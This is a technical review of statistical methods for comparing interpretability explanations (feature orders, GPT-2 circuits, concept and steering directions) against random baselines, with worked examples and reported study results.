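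A gap of zero is meant to mark an average explanation, with positive gaps for better ones and negative gaps for worse ones. Every order has exactly one reverse, and reversing an order flips the sign of its gap, for example from 0.40 to −0.40. The gaps of all possible orders therefore average exactly zero, whatever the model or metric.

An explanation with a gap of zero is guaranteed to be average only if an explanation and its inverse lie equally far from the mean, on opposite sides. This holds when each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which other features are visible. In the example, 0.70 and 0.30 are both 0.20 from the mean of 0.50, so the gap is exactly twice the explanation's distance from average. When features interact, this relationship is only approximate.

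For pixel flipping, the gap is essentially the "symmetric relevance gain" of Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. It is the area under the curve for removing the least important features first, minus the area for removing the most important first. A random order has the same expected area either way, so its expected score is zero.

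Blücher and colleagues wanted benchmarks to agree with one another. They ranked the same attribution methods, along with random importance scores, in 40 set-ups that differed in how they filled in removed regions, how many regions they divided the image into and which network they tested. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Ranking by the difference between the two scores produced only seven, which disagreed only about the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

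### Scoring every possible order

Eiras-Franco and colleagues used two small datasets, on which they could score every order of the features, to test how well the gap reflects an explanation's true standing. Avila uses 10 features to describe handwriting in a medieval Bible, giving 3,628,800 orders. Glass uses 9 features to describe pieces of glass, giving 362,880. The researchers trained a small network on each dataset, took five inputs from each and computed three numbers for every order: the pixel-flipping score, the gap, and the score minus the average score of K random orders, with K from 1 to 10.

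They then used Kendall's τ to check whether the gap ranked the orders as the original score did. τ is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The gap reached an average τ of 0.70 on Avila and 0.74 on Glass, which means it agreed with the original score on about 85 and 87 per cent of pairs. The random reference needed more than six draws to match it, which takes at least eight evaluations instead of two. The gap's advantage was larger among the best explanations.

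A single random draw gives a τ of 0.50 in such an experiment whenever scores have no ties. When two orders are compared, each has its own random reference, and the difference between the references has the same distribution as the difference between the orders. Half the time, the difference between the references favours the better order and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the other half, it is equally likely to be smaller or larger than the true difference, and only a larger one reverses the ranking, so one pair in four is ranked wrongly.

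This noise arises only because each explanation has its own random draws. If all explanations of one input share the same random orders, subtracting the average shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, even with K = 1. The saving of more than six draws therefore applies to researchers who test one explanation per input. Those who compare many explanations of the same input can reuse one larger random sample for all of them.

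### Larger inputs and other metrics

The pixels of an image can be ordered in far too many ways to enumerate, so Eiras-Franco and colleagues drew 10,000 random explanations for each of 25 inputs. They report how much τ rises when the gap replaces a single random reference.

| Data and unit of removal | Rise in τ |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits, pixels | 0.214 |
| Newsgroup posts, text features | 0.090 |
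| CIFAR photographs, 4-by-4 blocks | 0.054 |
| ImageNet photographs, 32-by-32 blocks, five networks | 0.108 to 0.150 |
| ImageNet photographs, single pixels, five networks | 0.016 to 0.040 |

Adding the results for ImageNet blocks to the 0.50 for one random draw implies a τ of about 0.61 to 0.65, which means that 80 to 83 per cent of pairs are in the right order instead of 75. If the scores followed a bell curve, two or three random draws would do as well. That estimate is rough, since the same calculation gives four draws for Avila, where the experiment found more than six. With single pixels, the gap is hardly better than one random draw. The figure of "more than six" therefore applies to two small tabular datasets and is not a general rule.

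How much the gap helps also depends on the metric. With two common faithfulness metrics that correlate importance scores with changes in the output, τ rose by 0.35 to 0.40. With a third, Faithfulness Correlation, it rose by less than 0.01. That metric often gives different results when run twice on the same input, so the inverse explanation's score is noisy too. With three of the five metrics that check whether the important pixels lie on the object, τ rose by about 0.50, the largest rise possible because it takes τ from 0.50 to 1. With the other two, it rose by 0.015 and 0.089.

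Eiras-Franco and colleagues also tested reliability. A reliable metric should give nearly the same scores and the same ranking of methods after a trivial change to the input or network, and different ones after a disruptive change. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, pixel flipping with one random reference scored 0.579 on pictures of clothing and 0.634 on ImageNet. It scored 0.801 and 0.849 with the gap. The scores of two metrics that check the location of important pixels changed by at most 0.026 in either direction. The improvement is large for pixel flipping, but this test measures consistency, not the probability that an explanation beat chance by luck.

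### A top-ranked explanation with a small gap

The gap can mislead when two features carry the same information. Suppose a network identifies a bird from a picture with three regions: beak, wing and sky. The beak alone gives an output of 0.80 and the wing alone 0.70. With both visible, the output is still 0.80, because the wing adds nothing to the beak. Sky always adds 0.15, and an empty picture gives 0. The six possible orders have these scores:

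| Order | Score | Rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, sky, wing | 0.900 | 1 | +0.067 |
| Beak, wing, sky | 0.850 | 2 | +0.200 |
| Wing, sky, beak | 0.833 | 3 | −0.067 |
| Wing, beak, sky | 0.817 | 4 | +0.133 |
| Sky, beak, wing | 0.683 | 5 | −0.133 |
| Sky, wing, beak | 0.650 | 6 | −0.200 |

The best order has a gap of only 0.067, half that of the order in fourth place. Its reverse also scores well because it begins with the wing, which is almost as informative as the beak. The reverse scores 0.833, above the average of 0.789, even though its negative gap should mean that it is worse than average. If the wing were exactly as informative as the beak, both orders would tie for first place with a gap of zero.

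A terrible explanation can also have a gap of zero. If the network needed the beak and the wing together and ignored the sky, "beak, sky, wing" and its reverse would both reveal the pair only at the last step, so they would tie for the worst score. An explanation with a small gap can therefore be excellent, average or terrible.

### What full enumeration adds

Scoring every order gives an exact p-value, with no sampling error. The p-value is the share of all orders that score at least as high as the explanation. The orders already include the explanation's own, so there is no need to add 1 to the counts. On Avila, an explanation that ranks 36,288th has a p-value of 0.01, and the best one has a p-value of about 0.0000003. In the four-feature example, the explanation scores 0.70, the best of 24 orders, so its p-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

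*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two references for this kind of test: a random order and the best order found by brute-force search. Full enumeration gives both.

The gap does not provide a p-value or a confidence interval, because its two scores do not show how widely the scores of other orders vary. A gap of 0.40 is the largest possible in the four-feature example but could be unremarkable on an input where the scores range more widely.

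Enumerating all 3,628,800 orders of ten features takes only 1,024 model runs, one for each subset of the features. Each order's score is computed from the outputs for 11 of these subsets, so a program can store the 1,024 outputs and reuse them for every order. About 93 separate pixel-flipping evaluations would take the same number of runs. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, which is feasible for a small model but not for a large one.

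Some metrics need no enumeration because a formula gives the number of possibilities. *Geo-SMILE* (2026) compares the top-ranked features with a set chosen by experts, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. One of its reference sets contains 58 of 168 districts in Hull, England. If 8 of an explanation's top 10 districts were in that set, the p-value would be about 0.003. Such a test measures agreement with experts rather than faithfulness.

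### Choosing between a screen and a test

The gap is good enough for tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, such as monitoring explanations from a large model or deciding which ones to examine more closely. An explanation with a gap near zero needs a proper comparison before anyone discards it, especially where features are likely to be redundant, as neighbouring image regions often are.

The gap also supports a valid test over many inputs. If a method ordered features at random, each gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A researcher can compute the mean gap over 500 images, flip the signs of the 500 gaps at random thousands of times, and see where the observed mean ranks among the means of the flipped gaps. The flips need no further model runs, so the test takes 1,000 evaluations. A significant result shows that the method's orders tend to beat their reverses. Because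 of interactions, it does not strictly show that they beat the average random order.

To claim that a particular explanation beats chance, a researcher needs to rank it among random alternatives. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random orders, so the test takes 20 evaluations, whereas measuring the gap to a single random order takes two. The difference is much smaller when a researcher compares ten attribution methods on the same image. Measuring each method's gap to its own random order takes 20 evaluations, while ranking each method against the same 19 random orders takes 29 in total and gives every method a p-value. These p-values are not independent, because an unlucky set of random orders affects them all.

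Even an exact p-value depends on what the random orders look like and on what replaces the removed pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels at first lowered a network's output faster than masking by an explanation, partly because isolated masked pixels make the image unfamiliar to the network. The study therefore masked random pixels only within the area that the attribution had selected. *MambaLIFT* (2026) is a useful precedent for choosing the replacement. Its main test on 1,000 images used the average colour, which was fixed in advance, and a second run used blurred pixels. The new method outperformed a version of integrated gradients in both.

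## Circuits compared with random circuits

Researchers also explain models by identifying parts of the network instead of parts of the input. In a language model, each attention head and feed-forward block receives the outputs of earlier ones. If each of these connections counts as an edge, even a small model has tens of thousands of edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges, running from input to output, that researchers propose as the mechanism for one task.

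One much-studied circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task score is the model's raw output for "Mary" minus its raw output for "John".

Researchers test a circuit by ablating all the other edges, which means replacing the values they carry. Zero ablation replaces these values with zeros, while patching replaces them with the values that the same edges carry when the model runs on a corrupted input, such as a similar sentence about other people. The circuit is faithful if its score stays close to the whole model's. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure the average squared difference between the two scores, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit. They point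 out that the researchers who discovered the indirect object circuit reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 without a reference point, so its significance is unclear.

### Three tests of an ideal circuit

An ideal circuit performs as well as the whole model, contains everything the task needs and has no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues designed a test for each requirement.

The equivalence test measures the share of inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the whole model. Under the null hypothesis, this share lies within 10 percentage points of one half. The test uses only the direction of each difference, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails as badly as one that is far worse.

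The independence test is a permutation test. The researcher removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything the task needs, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the whole model's scores on the same inputs. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that also detects nonlinear dependence. They then shuffle the whole model's scores among the inputs many times and count how often the shuffled data give a higher value. Their formula does not add one to both the count and the number of shuffles, as Phipson and Smyth recommend, so it can return a p-value of zero.

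To test minimality, Shi and colleagues remove one edge of the circuit at a time and measure how much the circuit's score changes. They need to compare this change with the effect of removing a useless edge, but nobody knows in advance which edges are useless. They therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume that it contributes nothing, and remove one of the edges the path added. They repeat this 10,000 times for the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. An edge of the real circuit counts as unnecessary if the share of random edges with a smaller effect is significantly below 90 per cent. The significance threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of edges tested, and a single unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail.

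In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it, so having less data makes a circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

### Ninety-six wins out of a hundred

The sufficiency test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the null hypothesis that the proposed circuit beats less than a chosen share of all possible random circuits on faithfulness. Shi and colleagues set this share at 0.9. They draw 100 random circuits, count how many are less faithful than the proposed circuit, and compute the p-value from the binomial distribution.

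A circuit that beats exactly 90 per cent of random circuits would win at least 95 of 100 comparisons with probability 0.058 and at least 96 with probability 0.024, so rejecting this null hypothesis at the 0.05 level takes 96 wins. If the null hypothesis is instead that the circuit beats half of all random circuits, 59 wins are enough, because the probability of at least 59 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is 0.044.

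The table compares these p-values with the rank-based p-value from the earlier sections, (1 + losses)/101.

| Wins out of 100 | Beats more than half | Beats more than 90% | Rank-based p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.044 | above 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 90 | below 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 95 | below 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| 96 | below 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.010 |

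A circuit that wins 59 of 100 comparisons is significantly better than the median random circuit, but that result is unremarkable. A randomly drawn circuit is equally likely to win any number of comparisons from 0 to 100, so about 42 per cent of the time it wins 59 or more, which is enough to meet the requirement to beat half. It wins 96 or more, enough to meet the 0.9 requirement, about 5 per cent of the time, so the 0.9 requirement screens out random circuits about as well as a rank test at the 0.05 level.

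Some good circuits also fail the stricter requirement. A circuit that truly beats 95 per cent of random circuits has only a 44 per cent chance of winning at least 96 out of 100 comparisons. Using more random circuits would help, because with 1,000 comparisons a circuit would need to win only about 92 per cent of them.

### How the random circuits set the difficulty

Shi and colleagues build each random circuit from random walks through the model, adding paths from input to output until it has at least a chosen number of edges, which guarantees that information can get through. The researcher can make the test harder by giving the random circuits more edges than the proposed one. However, a random circuit may then contain the whole proposed circuit, in which case it should be about as faithful. If 20 per cent of the random circuits contain it, it makes no sense to require the proposed circuit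 to beat more than 80 per cent of them.

The indirect object circuit and a "greater than" circuit were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The "greater than" circuit lets GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Two circuits in toy models were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges.

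Outperforming random circuits that contain 90 per cent of the model's edges is less surprising than it sounds, because nearly every such random circuit lacks some important edge and receives corrupted information in its place. If each edge were included independently with probability 0.9, a random circuit would contain all the edges of a 50-edge circuit only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

Random circuits matched on size can still differ from the tested circuit in other ways, such as which layers they use. Li and colleagues drew their random attention heads from the same layers as the heads under test, whereas Shi and colleagues' random paths can run through any layer. If edges in some layers affect the output more than edges in others, part of a circuit's advantage may come from the layers it uses.

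### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The synthetic circuits came from two short programs that a compiler had translated into model weights, so the correct circuits were known. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. Two of the four found circuits come from toy models. One handles induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The other handles docstrings, and its task is predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

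| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | none (identical scores) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

The synthetic circuits score exactly the same as their models, so the equivalence test cannot be run on them, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset contains only 40 sequences, which may be too few to reveal a weak dependence.

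Shi and colleagues report conflicting results for the docstring circuit. In the main text they state that it is minimal, but in an appendix they report that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly more than the random edges. They also found that they could remove a few of its edges without any loss of faithfulness.

The two GPT-2 circuits contain more superfluous edges. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, the greater-than circuit could lose about 50 per cent of its edges without becoming less faithful, and the indirect object circuit about 20 per cent. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, probably because some of its heads work against the correct answer. Both circuits still beat very large random circuits, so a circuit can do well on the sufficiency test even if many of its edges are superfluous.

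### When removing everything does less damage

The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the proposed circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Shi and colleagues first drew the random circuits from edges outside the proposed circuit. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the proposed circuit did significantly more damage. They then drew from the whole model, so a random circuit could include some of the proposed circuit's edges. The Docstring circuit failed this harder comparison, and the other three passed.

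In tests with larger random circuits, patching every edge in the model unexpectedly did less damage than patching the indirect object or greater-than circuit alone. This happened only when the replacement values came from corrupted inputs. With zero ablation, the proposed circuit's relative importance fell steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected.

A possible reason, which Shi and colleagues did not test, is that patching the whole model makes it respond as it would to the corrupted sentence. If that sentence is about Sarah, Jamie and April, it gives the model little basis for favouring Mary or John, so the score is near zero. Patching only the circuit leaves the other heads processing the original sentence. Some of them may push the output towards "John", which would make the score negative and so even further from the original score. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage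 from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with this kind of patching.

### Two circuits that explain equally well

A circuit can beat every random alternative without being the only good explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example described earlier, in which nodes A and B both copy a binary input X and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation keeps some nodes and sets the others to 0, and its error is the probability that its output differs from the network's.

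Suppose that X is 1 half the time. Keeping neither node gives an output of 0 and an error of 0.5. Keeping A, B or both gives an error of 0. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out keeping both, but A and B remain tied. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

More interventions separate the candidates. If a researcher forces A to 1, the network always outputs 1. An explanation that keeps only B still predicts X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. The last column of the table averages the error over five conditions, weighted equally for illustration: no intervention, A forced to 0 or 1, and B forced to 0 or 1.

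| Nodes kept | Error without intervention | Average error over five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Only the explanation with both nodes is always right. Finding the right interventions was easy because the two pathways were known. In a large network, backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that separate them as an open problem.

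The example also shows that Shi and colleagues' ideal requirements can conflict. A circuit containing only A matches the network and is minimal, but it fails on independence because B can do the task without it. A circuit containing both nodes passes on independence but fails on minimality, because removing either node alone has no effect. No circuit in this network meets all three requirements. When circuits in trained models fail, the cause may therefore be partly redundancy in the models and not only researchers' mistakes.

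### Different analysts, different circuits

Researchers searching for a circuit make many defensible choices, which can change what they find. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with the European Union's documentation rules for high-risk AI in mind. The study varied seven choices, including the search algorithm, ablation method, corrupted inputs and faithfulness metric, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criteria. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how many components take part.

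Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it came from a few components in late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced disagreement more than any other single standardisation, but only to 59.4 per cent. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their edges.

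Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes and turned them into statements in the same way. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27.5 per cent of the time and the random ones 42.3 per cent. Across all sizes, random circuits disagreed 67.7 per cent of the time, which made the discovered circuits seem less consistent than chance. This was an artefact of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 of the model's components, so all such circuits get the same description.

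This fairer comparison still averages over very different cases. In just over half of the equal-size pairs, the circuits have only ten edges, and at that size the discovered circuits disagreed 45 per cent of the time and the random ones 73 per cent. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than the random ones, at 43 to 57 per cent compared with at most 14 per cent. A random baseline for consistency therefore has to be reported separately for each circuit size.

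In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar variety but concluded that the circuits do the same job. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They searched for circuits in five models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

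Each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets with the same number of edges, which gives a rank-based p-value of 1/101. The random edges did not have to form connected paths, so they were probably easier to beat than Shi and colleagues' random circuits. But the 75 circuits differed greatly from one another. In the largest model, pairs of circuits found with words from the same band shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, hardly more than the 36.6 per cent for pairs from different bands.

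To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five sets of words and added the edges that appeared for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that set and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1.0 point. The extra edges were therefore useful but not specialised. The same procedure did detect specialisation in a separate task designed to make small models use different components for two rules.

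Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. The GPT-2 circuits matched in whether they answered correctly on 60 per cent of examples, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. But the smallest circuits were right on only 51 per cent of examples, about the rate expected from guessing between two names, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that work.

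Agreement between circuits is equally weak evidence that they share a mechanism. For models above 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. Their circuits were right 88 to 96 per cent of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes instead from the experiments with added edges and from others that swapped internal states between frequency bands. Both sets of results are compatible with the existence of many circuits that perform a task well but fail on different examples.

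How a circuit is run also affects its score. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in a circuit, including edges that the search rejected. For the edges common to all five sets of words, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A random circuit needs to be run the same way, or the comparison will favour whichever circuit keeps more edges.

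### Intervals that allow early stopping

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop the experiment when the results look convincing, but an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever the experiment stops.

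One version works like a series of bets. To rule out an average score of 0.90, the program starts with a capital of 1 and after each run multiplies it by 1 + λ(score − 0.90), where the stake λ is chosen using only earlier results. If the true average were 0.90, the capital would not grow on average and would have a chance of at most 5 per cent of ever reaching 20, so the program rules out 0.90 once the capital reaches 20. If every run scored 0.97 and the stake stayed at its maximum of 0.5, the capital would grow by 3.5 per cent per run and pass 20 after 88 runs.

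Asiaee used this on five indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small, with 3 to 13 attention heads. The score is the share of the model's normal behaviour that returns when the heads get their original values back during a run on a corrupted sentence. All five averaged between 0.959 and 0.972. Establishing an average of at least 0.90 took 102 runs for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit. A simpler interval that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875 runs for the 13-head circuit.

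These intervals measure how precise a score is, but random choices can still achieve the same score. In a separate experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept a random 256 of 512 internal units and tested whether the reduced network responded like the original when some units took their values from another image. With a tenth of the units swapped at a time, the two networks agreed 95.4 per cent of the time, and 249 runs were enough to establish agreement of at least 90 per cent.

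The same technique can compare an explanation with a random one by running both on the same inputs and tracking the difference. When half the units were swapped, a compression method that merges units disagreed with the original network 3.3 percentage points less often than the random selection did. The betting interval extended 1.6 points either side of this difference and excluded zero, while the simpler interval extended 6.7 points either side and included it. Asiaee reports only one random selection of each size, so the result does not show how many random selections the method would beat.

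### What a finite experiment can establish

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many interventions a claim about a circuit requires. To test a set of attention heads, they replace the heads' outputs with those from a different prompt and count a success if the model switches to that prompt's answer. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

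The number of interventions depends mainly on how far the best set lies above the threshold. For a single set with a true success rate μ and a threshold τ, the average evidence per intervention is

D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)),

and a test with a 5 per cent error rate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs at least ln(20)/D interventions on average. With a threshold of 0.90, a set that succeeds 95 per cent of the time needs at least about 180 interventions, and one that succeeds 91 per cent of the time needs about 5,200. Reducing the gap to a fifth raises the cost about 29-fold. Actual tests in small networks and GPT-2 models took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

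He and colleagues then tested 223 claims of this kind on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim beforehand, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions. The usual practice of measuring success on a fixed batch of prompts and taking the result at face value is much less reliable. In GPT-2 models where the exact answers were known, it was tried on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. The test used by He and colleagues accepted no such claims in 3,600 trials.

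Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes far more computation, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set rather than sample a few at random. Testing every single head in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Where feasible, an exhaustive search can also show whether a smallest circuit is unique. In each of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair of the 144 heads passed the 90 per cent threshold. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass it, although all six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the task.

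## Concept and steering directions compared with random directions

An explanation can also identify a direction in a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for a given input. A language model may compute several thousand activations per token at each layer, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If inputs that involve a concept tend to lie on one side of this space, the direction towards them can represent the concept. Researchers use such directions to measure how much a concept matters to an output, or shift the activations along them to change the output. A random direction might work as well for either purpose.

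### Concept vectors and random images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) built random comparisons into an early method of this kind, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Record one layer's activations for pictures of stripes and for a batch of random pictures.
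2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stripes.
3. Compute, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".
4. Report the share of photographs for which it would.

When there are more dimensions than pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures, so even a meaningless concept gets a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for zebras, but the test removed vectors for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras.

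The 500 runs use the same stripe pictures and zebra photographs, so their scores vary only because of the choice of random pictures. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of about 0.0045, and a mean of 0.52 would be highly significant even though the concept hardly matters. The published TCAV software also includes a stricter null, which uses vectors trained to separate random pictures from other random pictures.

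### From testing to steering

More recent work mainly uses directions to steer language models. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from n pairs of texts, in which one member shows the behaviour and the other does not. If h(x) stands for the activations at one layer, then

dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), v = (1/n) Σ dᵢ, and h′ = h + c·v.

The direction v is the difference between the two members of a pair, averaged over all pairs. While the model writes its answer, a program adds v, multiplied by a strength c, to the activations. A negative c reverses the direction.

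Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, paired questions such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel. They averaged the differences in activations across 64 pairs. Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers of a small model, Qwen3-4B, made the model decline to answer more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. Directions from pairs that shared a template had larger effects than directions from two unrelated sets of questions. Averaging keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, so if one set also has longer questions, the averaged direction will point partly towards length.

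### Matching the strength of the push

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change what the model writes. The simplest control is a random vector with the same norm as the tested one, but vectors with the same norm can disrupt a model to very different degrees.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered story-writing models towards or away from "social" events, which change the relationships between characters. In a pilot with Google's Gemma 4, strong steering in either direction made all 30 stories incoherent, while steering with a random vector of the same length made none incoherent. Incoherent stories contained no events and scored zero, so the share of social events fell by 23.7 percentage points in both directions.

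Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match directions by disruption instead. They measure how far steering changes the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For small pushes with a vector of length 1,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the more sensitive direction needs only half the strength. Luo and colleagues tuned every direction to a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 without looking at the behaviour under test.

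### Three families of random directions

The tested direction was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less ready to agree with a user's mistaken claim. On 128 test items it raised the model's preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.23 on the scale of its raw outputs. Luo and colleagues compared this with 320 random directions from each of three families:

- **Isotropic:** v = z/‖z‖, where z has independent, normally distributed coordinates. Every direction in the space is equally likely, and only the strength of the push matches.
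- **Main subspace:** v = Ua/‖Ua‖, where U contains the eight directions along which the activations vary most and a holds eight normal random numbers. These directions stay where most of the activations' variation is.
- **Sign-randomised:** v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This keeps the original pairs and the averaging procedure but scrambles which member of each pair counts as positive.

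The table also uses cosines to show how closely each family aligns with the tested direction. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Family | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that match or beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
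| Main subspace | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the direction passed against the first two families but not the third.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, isotropic random directions are almost always nearly at right angles to the tested direction, so beating them is a modest achievement. The main-subspace family is a harder test. Its cosines with the tested direction would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354, if the tested direction lay entirely within the eight-dimensional subspace. The measured value is 0.338, which implies that about nine tenths of the tested direction's squared length lies within the subspace.

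Some items also got worse, which the average concealed. Luo and colleagues required the seventh-worst of the 128 items to improve more than it did under random directions. It moved 1.5 points the wrong way, and the direction failed this requirement against all three families. The full set of requirements can be met. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French met them against all three families in two models, but it no longer passed in either model when the researchers allowed for a slight departure from the assumed randomness.

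### Why random signs can leave a direction intact

Sign randomisation removes the concept only on average. Suppose all the differences dᵢ point in the same direction, which would be ideal evidence for a concept. Any average with random signs then points in either that direction or its opposite. With 100 differences of equal length, this average is typically about a tenth as long as the original, but matching the strength restores its length. About half of the random directions are then identical to the tested one, so the p-value is about 0.5 even if the steering works perfectly.

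Real differences agree less closely, but the same thing happens in part. All four random directions that beat the tested one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close copies of it. Luo and colleagues derive a formula that predicts the spread of the cosines:

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the tested direction with length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is close to 1 when the individual differences lie mostly along their average. It was 0.61 here, against a measured spread of 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs does not solve the problem. In 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

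The p-value is still valid if the two members of each pair are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. However, a non-significant result against this family is weak evidence that the tested direction is unrelated to the concept, because some directions in the family point the same way.

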